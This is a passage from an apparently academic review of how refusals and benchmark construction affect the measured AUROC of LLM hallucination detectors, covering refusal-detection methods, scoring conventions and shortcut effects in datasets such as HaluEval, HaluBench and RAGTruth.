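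Excluding refusals limits the evaluation to statements that can be true or false. For each response that isn't a refusal, Ravichander and colleagues compute the share of its facts that a trusted source doesn't support, and average these shares to get the hallucination score. But the model's refusals then determine which questions remain in the test. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also report the response ratio, the share of prompts that the model answered, and a utility score. A refusal earns a utility of 0 on tasks where the model should answer and 1 on tasks where it should refuse.

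Their results on writing biographies show why the extra numbers are needed. With refusals left out, Llama-2 70B did better than the smaller Llama-2 13B, with a hallucination score of 0.34 compared with 0.51. But the larger model refused 35% of the requests and the smaller one refused practically none, so the larger model did worse when refusals counted as failures, with a utility of 0.43 compared with 0.49.

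Keeping refusals as a third class preserves the most information. Moon follows a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to give refusals partial credit. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal something in between, such as 0.75. If a refusal earns 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The scale with a 3-point penalty is equivalent. This works for scoring a model, but an AUROC can't use three classes. Researchers who test detectors can still publish all three labels with the detector scores, so readers can apply the convention that fits their use.

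If a detector is meant to warn users of false statements, the most sensible default seems to be leaving refusals out of the main AUROC and reporting their number. If it is used to decide when to retry or call a larger model, refusals should count as incorrect answers.

### Ways of finding refusals

The easiest method is to search for stock phrases. Suresh and colleagues did this to check that refusals didn't dominate the answers they had labelled as hallucinations. They used seven phrases: "don't know", "do not know", "don't have", "do not have", "can't", "cannot" and "unable". On TriviaQA, at most 0.9% of any model's main answers contained one of them.

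Some of the matches weren't refusals. One question asked who is featured on Puff Daddy's "Can't Hold Me Down", and the model answered that Jimmy Page is featured on "can't hold me down". The title alone triggered the match. The featured artist is the rapper Mase, so a filter that excluded this response would have removed a hallucination from the test.

The list did far worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that models answer after reasoning in writing. It matched 22.1% of Llama 3.1's main answers, apparently mostly because words like "cannot" are common in ordinary reasoning. Only 26.9% of this model's answers were labelled "hallucination", so a reader who took every match for a refusal might conclude that most answers with that label were refusals. Suresh and colleagues recognise that the list overcounts refusals. It could also miss some, since it doesn't include "not sure" or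 "no information".

A longer list of phrases catches more refusals but also produces more false matches. Lim and colleagues use 35 phrases for safety refusals and 52 for epistemic abstentions. The safety list includes "i'm sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", any of which could easily occur in an answer about law or medicine. The researchers apply these lists only after identifying a response as an abstention, to determine its type, so false matches do less harm than they would in a general filter.

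A second method is to require fixed wording for refusals. In one task, *HALOGEN* tells the model to respond with "no response" if it can't answer, and Moon tested the instruction "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." A program can detect these replies with almost no errors. But the instruction changes how often models refuse, as Moon's results below show.

The third method is to use an LLM judge that can label an answer with a verdict such as "not attempted", as well as "correct" or "incorrect". A judge can recognise a refusal in any wording and distinguish it from a song title that reads like one. Trained classifiers do the same for safety refusals. As with correctness labels, the only way to know whether a method works is to compare its results with human labels.

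| Method | What it identifies | Responses checked | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge (Lim and colleagues) | Epistemic abstentions | 200 | 89% | 0.78 |
| WildGuard, a trained classifier (Lim and colleagues) | Safety refusals | 200 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3Guard, a trained classifier (Zhou and colleagues) | Safety refusals | 400 | 98.5% | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-70B as judge (Ravichander and colleagues) | Refusing to describe a meeting that never happened | 100 | 83% | Not reported |
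| Qwen3-30B as judge (Moon) | Correct, wrong or refusal | 240 | 97.1% | 0.95 |
| Phrase rule (Moon) | Correct, wrong or refusal | 240 | 83.8% | 0.74 |

Safety refusals seem easier to identify than "I don't know" responses, probably because models phrase them in similar ways. In the check by Zhou and colleagues, three experts labelled 200 responses that the classifier had called refusals and 200 that it hadn't. The classifier was wrong on six of the first group and none of the second. But the prompts were chosen to provoke safety refusals. In ordinary trivia, where such refusals are rare, a larger share of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

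The kappa of 0.78 for abstentions comes from a hard sample. Lim and colleagues had altered the models' activations, which produced many replies that reject the question but answer it anyway. Their judge flagged some direct answers as abstentions and missed some rejections as short as a plain "no". Based on the published figures, the judge wrongly flagged about 9 of the 200 responses and missed about 13 abstentions. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall abstention rates were close, at 44% for the judge and 46% for people. The judge is therefore accurate enough for estimating a refusal rate, but less reliable for deciding which individual answers to exclude.

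### A phrase rule that missed most refusals

Moon's November 2026 study is the clearest warning about phrase rules. It covers models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four open families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training. The models answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. In the main test, the prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75% and said that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

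An LLM judge, Qwen3-30B, then labeled refusals "not attempted". Separately, a program counted any of the same replies as a refusal if its first sentence contained one of ten phrases, including "I don't know", "not sure" and "abstain".

The program missed nearly every refusal by three of the four families. Among 1,000 replies from the final version of Tulu 3, the judge found 52 refusals and the program found one of them. For OLMo 2, the program found 2 of 47. These models rarely said they were abstaining. A reply might discuss the question's subject at length without naming the answer. For one additional model, trained to reason before replying, the judge counted 20% of replies as refusals and the program counted 1%.

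On 60 replies that the LLM judge and the program graded differently, the judge matched the human labels 86.7% of the time and the program 10.0%. A second LLM judge from a different company agreed with the first on whether a reply was a refusal in 97.5% of a larger sample.

The choice of grader also affected conclusions about the models' confidence. Moon compared the models' refusals with the answers that P(True) rated least likely to be correct, to test whether the models declined the right questions. For most models, the program found too few refusals to make this comparison. For the other four, the share of refused questions that the model would have answered correctly was higher than the share of correct answers among those P(True) rated lowest. The gap was 9.7 percentage points according to the judge and 29.6 according to the program. Some of the difference between these two figures arises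 because the program also grades correctness differently.

Requiring the fixed reply "I abstain" reduced how often the two graders disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal, from 9.3% of cases to 0.4%. But the instruction also raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. Even when the prompt didn't mention scoring, the rate rose from 4% to 54%.

Raising the threshold stated in the instruction from 50% to 90% should have made the models refuse more, but the refusal rate fell by 0.8 points, so the extra refusals weren't a careful response to the scoring rule. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered the refusal rate to 9%, and replacing the scoring rule with a sentence inviting the model to say "I don't know" raised it to 55%.

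This would make the test nearly useless for evaluating a detector. On the 500 questions that Moon used to test the instruction, the models answered an average of about 45 and got about 7 of those wrong. An AUROC based on 7 incorrect answers has a huge margin of error, and it would cover only the few questions that the model answered. An LLM judge that reads unrestricted replies is slower and makes some mistakes, but it doesn't change how the model answers.

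### When the method gets it wrong

Refusal detection can miss refusals and can also discard real attempts, and both errors are large for the final OLMo 3 model. The phrase rule counts 377 of the model's 1,000 evaluation replies as answers. The LLM judge labels 143 of these (38%) as refusals, though about a quarter of the 143 hit the length limit. The phrase rule also removes about 64 replies that the judge labels as real attempts, more than a fifth of all attempts. These numbers are high partly because the prompt included a scoring rule that encouraged refusals. Without that scoring rule, the same model refused 12% of the time.

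Missed refusals are usually labelled incorrect because they don't match the reference answer. A detector's measured performance then improves if it gives high scores to phrases like "that is hard to determine", which is much easier than recognising a false claim. If it gives refusals low scores, its performance looks worse because it didn't flag statements that aren't false. Missing refusals matters little when the scoring convention already counts them as incorrect.

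False matches distort the results under every convention. If the evaluator excludes refusals, real answers are also removed, and not at random, because hedged answers and long chains of reasoning are the most likely to contain the listed phrases. If refusals count as incorrect, a correct answer containing "cannot" is marked incorrect. If they count as acceptable, the false claim about Jimmy Page is scored as a success.

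Researchers should decide how to identify refusals and how to count them before they look at any detector scores. Refusals often resemble one another, so a detector may give most of them similar scores, and moving them all from one class to the other can shift the AUROC considerably. Someone who tries several rules and keeps the one with the best result will overstate the detector's performance, as would someone who chose a labelling method in the same way.

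A rule chosen early can still be inaccurate. Moon settled on the first-sentence rule and logged the decision before grading any replies, but the rule missed nearly all the refusals from nine of the twelve models. Another grader and a few hundred human labels exposed the problem. This check can also be done before computing any detector scores, since it needs only the questions, the replies and the reference answers.

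## How excluding refusals changes the results

How the evaluator counts refusals can greatly change a detector's AUROC. The size of the change depends on how common refusals are and on the scores the detector gives them.

### Wrong answers and refusals in one class

Suppose the evaluator counts refusals as incorrect, and they make up a share r of the incorrect class. The AUROC compares a random member of that class with a random correct answer. A share r of these comparisons involves a refusal and the rest involve a wrong answer, so

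AUROC = (1 − r) × W + r × R

W is the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one, which is also the AUROC with refusals excluded. R is the chance that a refusal scores higher than a correct answer. Ties count as one half in both.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and 300 wrongly, and refuses 200. Refusals make up 200 of the 500 responses in the incorrect class, so r = 0.4. Suppose also that two hypothetical detectors, a probe and an entropy measure, detect wrong answers equally well (W = 0.75). The probe nearly always scores refusals higher than correct answers (R = 0.98), so its AUROC is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.98, or 0.84. The entropy measure usually scores refusals lower than correct answers (R = 0.30), so its AUROC is only 0.57.

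If refusals count as acceptable, they join the correct answers instead. They make up a share q of that group, and the formula becomes

AUROC = (1 − q) × W + q × V

where V is the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a refusal. In the example, q is 200 out of 700, or 0.29. If V is 0.10 for the probe and 0.90 for the entropy measure, the results are as follows.

| Refusals count as | Probe | Entropy measure |
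|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Excluded | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Acceptable | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The two detectors are equally good at telling wrong answers from correct ones, but the developer of either could make it win easily by choosing how refusals are handled.

Counting refusals as incorrect instead of excluding them changes the AUROC by r × (R − W), where r is the fraction of the incorrect class that are refusals, R is the AUROC for separating refusals from correct answers, and W is the AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones. The choice has little effect when refusals are rare. If they make up only 2% of the incorrect class, an AUROC of 0.75 with refusals excluded can rise by at most 0.005 or fall by at most 0.015 when they are included.

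The formula also gives a lower bound on W when a paper reports only the AUROC with refusals included. Since R can't exceed 1, W must be at least (AUROC − r) / (1 − r). If r = 0.4, an AUROC of 0.84 means that W is at least 0.73. If r = 0.7, the same AUROC means only that W is at least 0.47, so the detector might be no better than chance on wrong answers. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper gives the number of refusals.

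### Why an entropy measure gives refusals low scores

Semantic entropy could easily produce an R of 0.30. If a model responds to a question ten times with some version of "I don't know", all ten responses mean the same thing, and the entropy is 0. Many correct answers also have an entropy of 0, because the model gives the same answer every time. Suppose 60% of correct answers and all refusals score 0. A refusal then ties with 60% of the correct answers and scores lower than the rest. Each tie counts as half, so R is half of 0.6, or 0.30.

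Refusals aren't always this consistent. If six of the ten samples are refusals and the other four are all different guesses, the entropy is 1.23, which is higher than for most correct answers. R depends on how consistently the model refuses, so evaluators need to measure R for each model.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, describe the same problem for per-token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each word-piece of a single response. "I don't know" is a stock phrase, so a model trained to decline produces it with low entropy. They write that entropy cannot distinguish these refusals from confident correct answers, and that the signal will weaken as models learn to say they don't know more often. They list this as a limitation and give no figures for it.

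Whether low entropy on refusals hurts a detector depends on what the detector is meant to find. Mason and Anand tested five models on answerable questions and on questions with no true answer, such as ones about invented people. Entropy separated the two kinds of question with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88. In that test, a refusal to describe an invented person should score high, so low entropy counts against the detector. If the task were to find false statements, the same refusal should score low, and the 0.57 in the example would understate how well entropy performs.

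### How a probe can learn the wording of refusals

If 40% of the "incorrect" examples used to train a probe are refusals, the probe can reduce its errors most easily by learning to distinguish refusals from answers. This is probably easy, because refusals use a small set of phrases, and a model's activations at the end of "I don't have enough information" must differ in many ways from those at the end of "Portugal". A weighted sum of activations can detect these differences even if they carry no information about which answers are true.

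Suppose a probe learns nothing else. It gives every refusal a high score and every answer the same low one, so W is 0.5 and R is 1. Its AUROC is then

(1 − r) × 0.5 + r = (1 + r) / 2

With r = 0.4, this comes to 0.70, which many papers would call moderately good. Matching answers against a list of stock phrases would give the same score if it found every refusal. Papers that count refusals as incorrect should report this figure as a baseline, for the same reason that answer length is a useful one.

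Removing refusals from the test set would reveal a probe that detects only refusals, because its AUROC would drop to 0.5. Removing them from the training set too is better. If refusals make up much of the training set, the probe may detect wrong answers less well than it could have, and the test would then understate how much information about correctness the activations contain.

Refusals have a negligible effect on AUROC when they are rare. Suresh and colleagues found refusal rates of 0.9% or less on TriviaQA. At those rates, even if only a fifth of the answers were incorrect, refusals would make up less than 5% of the incorrect class, and recognising all of them would raise an AUROC of 0.80 by less than 0.01.

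### What exclusion takes out of the test

Excluding refusals gives the two hypothetical detectors the same score, as it should, but it also changes which mistakes remain in the test. Models tend to refuse questions they would have got wrong, so the remaining mistakes are those where the model was not uncertain enough to refuse. These are likely to be harder to detect.

The best evidence for this comes from Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, a set of questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. They asked models 2,579 image-based questions with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5 refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%, typically explaining that the figure was missing. The researchers then asked the refused questions again and told the models to choose an answer even if they couldn't see the figure. GPT-5 got 25.0% of these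 right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, where random guessing would get about 20%, so the models knew almost nothing about the questions they had refused. On the questions they had answered without the images, their published scores imply that they got 64% and 62% right.

Excluding refusals can lower a detector's AUROC even when the detector scores the remaining answers as before. Suppose an older model never refuses and makes 500 mistakes. Of these, 200 are wild guesses, which the detector separates from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.95, and 300 are confident errors, which it separates with an AUROC of 0.62. Its overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.62, or about 0.75. A newer version of the model refuses to answer the 200 questions it would have guessed at, and nothing else changes. With refusals excluded, the AUROC falls to 0.62, because the errors that were easiest to detect are no longer counted.

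The 0.62 is still the relevant figure for someone who wants to add the detector to the newer model, because it measures how well the detector works on the answers users will see. But the drop from 0.75 to 0.62 doesn't show that the newer model's errors have become harder to detect.

Not every refusal reflects missing knowledge. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that search a collection of Korean policy reports before answering. The simplest system was strictly instructed to refuse if the passages it found didn't contain the answer. It refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. In about half of these cases, the search had found at least one of the passages annotators had marked as evidence, but seldom all of them. Excluding refusals therefore also removes some questions that the system would have answered with a less cautious prompt.

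If evaluators exclude refusals, a sentence in the system prompt can change both the set of questions scored and the share of mistakes among the answers, without any change to the model itself. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, asked models the same short factual questions under four system prompts that encouraged more or less caution. Accuracy on the questions each model attempted was higher under the prompt that led to the most refusals than under the one that led to the fewest. Across the five models reported, the difference averaged 49% of a model's mean accuracy on attempted questions, and for Gemma-3-12B it was 96%.

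Excluding refusals still allows a fair comparison of two detectors on one model's answers, since both are scored on the same remaining answers. It causes most of its problems in comparisons across models, because models refuse different questions and the remaining test sets therefore differ.

### How far refusal rates differ

Refusal rates differ widely between models. For *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues wrote 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages. The refusal rates of 13 models from 2024 on these questions ranged from 1% for Mistral-Nemo to 83% for Llama-3.1-8B.

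The table applies the formula to four of these models. The share r comes from the published rates of refusals and correct answers. The last two columns show what the hypothetical probe and entropy measure would score if W, the AUROC on wrong answers, were 0.75 for every model.

| Model | Questions refused | Refusals as a share of the incorrect class | Probe | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
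| GPT-4o | 4% | 9% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 70% | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 91% | 0.96 | 0.34 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, counting refusals as incorrect would turn the test of a hallucination detector into a test of whether it flags refusals. A paper could report an AUROC of 0.96 to which the wrong answers contributed almost nothing.

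Excluding refusals also makes AUROC estimates less precise on this model, because only 17% of the questions remain. A 500-question test would leave about 85 answers, roughly half of them wrong. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would then have a margin of error of about ±0.10, by Hanley and McNeil's formula. On GPT-4o, about 479 answers would remain, and the margin would be ±0.04.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar range of refusal rates among 25 models in *KGHaluBench*. They picked entities at random from Wikidata, a large public database, and asked the models for a short overview of each, including three specific facts. GPT-4.1 declined 0.33% of the time and GPT-oss-20b 55.93%. Rates can differ widely even between similarly named models from one company, as GPT-5 declined 10% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 50%.

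A model's refusal rate varies between tests, so evaluators have to count refusals on the test set they are using. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions in *HalluLens* but only 31% in *KGHaluBench*, and Gemma-2-9B refused 23% and 3% respectively.

Robertson and colleagues exclude refusals when they calculate how often a model describes the wrong thing entirely, and this can change which model looks better. GPT-oss-20b described the wrong thing in 50% of its attempts and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%, but GPT-oss-20b attempted far fewer questions. As a share of all questions, the figures are about 22% and 30%, so GPT-oss-20b looks better. The rate per attempt matters to someone who has received an answer from one of the models, and the rate per question matters to someone counting the false descriptions each model produces.

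### Studies that scored refusals in several ways

Xun et al. and Khoeurn et al. both report results under more than one convention. Their results show how easily a comparison can change, but not how far a real detector's AUROC would move, because they measured the accuracy of the models' answers rather than the AUROC of a detector.

The Japanese study measured how much the images help by the drop in accuracy when they are removed. Its main results count refusals as wrong, because an exam rewards correct answers and a model shouldn't be able to raise its score by skipping hard questions. An appendix gives results in percentage points for the two GPT-5 models under two other ways of handling refusals.

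| Model | Refusals count as wrong | Refused questions excluded | Refusals replaced by the accuracy of forced guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.9 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.1 | 12.2 | 18.1 |

The two models appear to benefit equally from the images when refusals count as wrong, but GPT-5 benefits by almost 5 points more than the other model when refused questions are excluded. Xun and colleagues call counting refusals as wrong the most conservative convention. That is true for accuracy, but for both models this convention gives the largest benefit from the images.

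They consider both alternatives better reflections of how the models use images. But excluding the refused questions seems to go too far, because it removes the questions on which the image helped most. The published figures imply that the models answered about two thirds of these questions correctly with the image in view, compared with a quarter when guessing without it. The last column keeps these questions and gives the models credit for what they could have guessed, which makes it the most believable of the three.

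The appendix doesn't correct the results of a third model, Gemma 4 31B, which also refused some questions without the image. Its refusals were less consistent in form, and the researchers had estimated their frequency only on a small subset. Correcting only the models whose refusals are consistent in form can make the comparison unfair in a new way.

The Korean study graded answers from 0 to 2 on 100 questions, ten of which the reports couldn't answer. A clean refusal could earn full marks on those ten. The study's own system, MARO, uses five language-model agents to plan, search, choose, write and check an answer. On the 90 answerable questions, it scored 0.141 higher than the simple system, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.274. On all 100, its lead shrank to 0.060, with an interval of −0.080 to 0.200. Two stripped-down versions of MARO led the simple system by 0.100 and 0.093 on the 90 questions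 but trailed it by 0.037 and 0.010 on all 100, although all four intervals include zero.

The simple system gained so much from the extra ten questions because it refused all of them. MARO never refused outright, and its responses mostly stated that evidence was missing and then offered something related.

Excluding refusals, a third way of scoring that Khoeurn and colleagues don't report, would probably have reversed the main result. The simple system averaged 1.32 on the answerable questions, including the 18 or 19 that it refused. If the judge gave those refusals 0, as seems likely, the system averaged about 1.66 on the questions it did answer, compared with MARO's 1.46 on all 90. But the higher average leaves out about a fifth of the questions, and those may have been harder than the rest for MARO too. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both systems answered.

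### Reporting enough to recover every convention

The easiest remedy is to report the AUROC with and without refusals, along with the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answered. A large gap between the two AUROCs shows that the detector scores refusals very differently from wrong answers, and the coverage shows how much of the test the AUROC without refusals describes.

Evaluators can, with little extra effort, publish the three pairwise chances W, R and V and the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. A reader can then calculate the AUROC under any of the conventions, or for a different refusal rate. For the hypothetical probe, the values would be 0.75, 0.98 and 0.10. From these, a reader can see that the probe scores refusals above everything else, which neither the 0.84 nor the 0.75 would reveal alone. This requires detector scores for refusals, which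 pipelines that discard refusals early don't compute.

The result is only a projection for a different refusal rate. If a model starts refusing more questions, a different set of wrong answers will remain, and W may change as it did in the example with the older and newer models.

### Comparing models on the questions they all answered

To compare detector results across models, evaluators can keep only the questions that every model answered. This works well for two or three models that seldom refuse, but becomes impractical as the number of models grows. In *KGHaluBench*, one of the 25 models refuses 56% of the questions. With refusal rates like these, at most 44% of the questions would remain, and only if the other models refused no questions outside that 56%. If the models refused independently of one another, about 0.5% would remain. The actual share is presumably between these two figures,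 since models tend to find the same obscure subjects difficult.

The shared questions are also likely to be the easiest, on which the best models make few mistakes. A shared set of 300 questions could still be too small if a model got only 15 wrong. Even a large enough set would test detectors on well-known subjects, and the results may not hold for obscure ones, where users most need a warning.

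Dropping the few models that refuse most often from the comparison can help more than adding questions. Those models' results can appear separately, with the coverage for each.

### Forcing an answer in a second pass

The remaining option is to get an answer to every question. Pan and colleagues first let the model answer or refuse. They then repeat the refused questions with a system prompt that removes the option to refuse. Every question then has an answer that a judge can mark correct or incorrect, so the set of questions is again the same for every model.

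They use the forced answers to measure how well a model's refusals match its ignorance. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the chance that a model refuses a question and the chance that it gets the question wrong. One response per question doesn't reveal either chance, so they estimate the correlation from four counts: refused or not, crossed with right or wrong. They assume that a tendency to refuse and a tendency to err both follow bell curves across the questions, and find the correlation ρ between the two that best fits the counts. The index is then

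(6 / π) × arcsin(ρ / 2)

For example, suppose a model refuses half of the questions. When forced to answer, it gets 75% of the refused questions wrong, compared with 25% of the others. The best fit is ρ = 0.71, and the index is 0.69. If the model were wrong equally often on both halves, the index would be 0.

The index varied less with the system prompt than accuracy on attempted questions did. Between the most and least cautious prompts, it changed by an average of about 18% of its mean value, rising for some models and falling for others, compared with 49% for accuracy. As a check, Pan and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and used the share of refusals as a detector score. Across models, the index had a correlation of 0.85 with the AUROC of that score. The index is therefore useful to report alongside an AUROC that excludes refusals, because it measures how well the model's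 own refusals filter out mistakes before the detector has to handle the rest.

Forced answers can also go into the detector's test set, but the detector scores then have to be recomputed under the second prompt, because an entropy based on ten refusals doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about the guess that replaced them. Some models will still refuse, and in the Japanese study, between 2% and 4% of the second attempts gave no usable answer.

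Mixing answers from the two prompts could also let a detector score above chance just by identifying which prompt an answer came from. In that study, about three quarters of the forced answers were wrong, compared with well under half of the others. In GPT-5 mini's results without images, flagging every forced answer and nothing else would give an AUROC of about 0.62. A probe could learn to identify forced answers if they have a recognisable style.

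Asking all the questions under the no-refusal prompt avoids the problem, but it requires generating new answers to every question, including those the model already answered. The resulting AUROC is suitable for comparing detectors across models with very different refusal rates. It isn't a good estimate of how a detector will perform in a product that allows refusals, because the model would refuse many of the questions it guessed wrong in the test.

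## Testing whether a high AUROC comes from the benchmark itself

Even with accurate labels and no refusals, a detector can have a high AUROC because it detects something that happens to accompany errors in one dataset. If people wrote all the correct answers in a test and a language model wrote all the wrong ones, a detector of machine-written text would separate them perfectly. It would be useless for finding errors in a product where one model writes every answer.

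### Wrong answers written to order

Researchers can collect wrong answers by letting a model answer freely and labelling the results, or by instructing a model to write something false. According to *UHGEval* (2023), an early benchmark of Chinese models, most benchmarks of the time used the second method.

One of them, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), is still popular. It uses 10,000 questions and their right answers from the HotpotQA dataset. Li, Cheng and colleagues told ChatGPT to write an answer to each question that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect", for example by contradicting the facts supplied with the question. ChatGPT wrote two such answers per question and then chose the more plausible one. The instructions let a wrong answer run about five words longer than the right one. The right and wrong answers therefore have different authors, and can differ in length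 and style as well as in truth.

This matters little for the original purpose, which was to see whether language models can identify a false answer they are given, but it matters more for detectors that use a model's activations. In these tests, researchers record the activations while the model processes a pre-written answer, a set-up called teacher forcing. A probe trained this way may learn how the model responds to two kinds of text, which may not resemble what happens inside the model when it generates an error itself.

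HaluEval also includes 5,000 replies that ChatGPT wrote freely, and human labellers found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. Since ChatGPT wrote all of these replies, those with and without hallucinations don't differ in authorship. However, Li, Cheng and colleagues kept only the queries for which three sampled replies differed most. Disagreement between samples therefore varies less across these queries, so a detector based on it would probably have a lower AUROC than on unfiltered queries.

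Balancing the classes helps only with the properties that researchers think to balance. *HalluSAE* (2026) trains and tests a detector on 1,800 HaluEval answers, which it balances for length and question difficulty, but the classes could still differ in wording.

### The PARALLAX comparison

*PARALLAX* is the largest attempt so far to measure how much these differences matter. It covers 22 detectors, six datasets and 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but it used all the detectors only with Llama-3.3-70B. It tested the other 11 models with four detectors on two datasets.

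The table shows the AUROCs of two probes on Llama-3.3-70B, next to a control that compares only texts. DRIFT is a new probe that uses the differences between activations at four layers.

| Dataset | Answers, according to *PARALLAX* | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Pre-written | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Pre-written | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Pre-written | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
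| Legal cases | Pre-written | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | Freely generated | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | Not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The control measures how similar a wrong answer's words are to those of the reference answer:

similarity = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The control needs no language model, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval. *PARALLAX* concludes that detectors with similar AUROCs on HaluEval may be relying on surface wording, and flags any whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

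The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control uses the reference answer, which no detector has. In HaluEval, the correct answer is the reference answer, so its similarity score is 1, and nearly any wrong answer would score lower even if correct and wrong answers had exactly the same style. This makes the score more like an overlap metric for labelling answers than a detector. The printed formula also gives one number per question instead of one per answer, so the code must do something more to produce an AUROC.

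A rerun of DRIFT is more convincing. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 on HaluEval's pre-written answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. But the model's answers also contained different mistakes and needed new labels, so wording may not explain the whole drop. The 0.96 is also uncertain. It comes from the main table, but the AUROC on the pre-written answers is 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a table of transfers between datasets.

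SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also odd if the answers are so easy to tell apart. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.99 on the same benchmark with a similar probe, also on the last token's activations. The prompts or the code presumably differed.

### What HaluBench contains

In *Lynx*, the paper that introduced HaluBench, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) assembled the dataset from six sources. For four of them, they used 500 reference answers as the correct class and had GPT-4o alter another 500 just enough to make them false. The fifth source is HaluEval's set of 10,000 questions, and the sixth is 900 responses from RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* instead describes HaluBench as freely generated and labelled by an LLM judge, which makes the two probes' 0.91 on it look like the encouraging result in the comparison.

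About two thirds of HaluBench is therefore HaluEval, and only the RAGTruth responses, 6% of the total, are freely generated. Most of the labels come from how the answers were made, though annotators who checked 200 examples from the four altered sources agreed with the labels on 94%. The 0.91 mostly reflects performance on pre-written answers, and the text control's 0.77 on the same data is another reason to interpret it cautiously.

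That leaves RAGTruth, whose responses language models wrote freely and people labelled. Most detectors were close to chance on it. *PARALLAX* reports that all methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, although its table also lists 0.78 for a probe that uses the variation in activations across ten samples and 0.39 for a detector called PRISM.

### One task with most of the errors

Freely generated answers can contain shortcuts too. RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions from supplied passages, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data. Models make far more mistakes when describing businesses.

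*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the AUROC by comparing published detectors with a rule that calls every business description a hallucination and everything else correct. One of the detectors, ReDeEP, combines how much the model attends to the supplied text with how much it draws on stored knowledge. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with counts calculated from the published rates.

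| Task | Responses | With hallucinations | AUROC of ReDeEP | AUROC of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 150 | 123 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Answering questions | 150 | 52 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarising news | 150 | 51 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three | 450 | 226 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses and 27 of the 224 others. Its AUROC is 0.71, although it ignores the content of the response. The two versions of ReDeEP score 0.73 and 0.75, and SAPLMA scores 0.70. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the rule scores 0.81 and both versions of ReDeEP score 0.82.

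Nearly three quarters of the incorrect–correct pairs in the table compare responses to different tasks. Judging by the published figures, the first version of ReDeEP ranks about 80% of those pairs correctly, compared with 79% for the rule. It ranks only about 55% of same-task pairs correctly. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe that recognised the JSON task perfectly from the model's activations. A detector could therefore use this information, but the result doesn't show that any particular detector does.

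The linear probe stayed above chance within each task, which seems to conflict with the near-chance results in *PARALLAX*. One likely reason is that RAGTruth's responses come from six older models, and Llama-3.3-70B isn't one of them. If the comparison used the original responses, as its expert labels suggest, then Llama-3.3-70B's activations came from processing other models' mistakes, whereas the linear probe in the table used Llama-2-7B's activations on its own responses. The test set was also small. With 100 responses, a fifth of the 500 in the sample, a useless detector could easily get an AUROC anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62. So the near-chance results don't show that probes fail on a model's own free answers.

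### Errors with different origins

An average can also hide differences between kinds of error. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training data. A model that names Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person may have no information about that person.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the Obama mistake an associated hallucination and the Portland one unassociated. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences built from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. They counted the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

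They then tested each detector on correct answers mixed with errors of one kind.

| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
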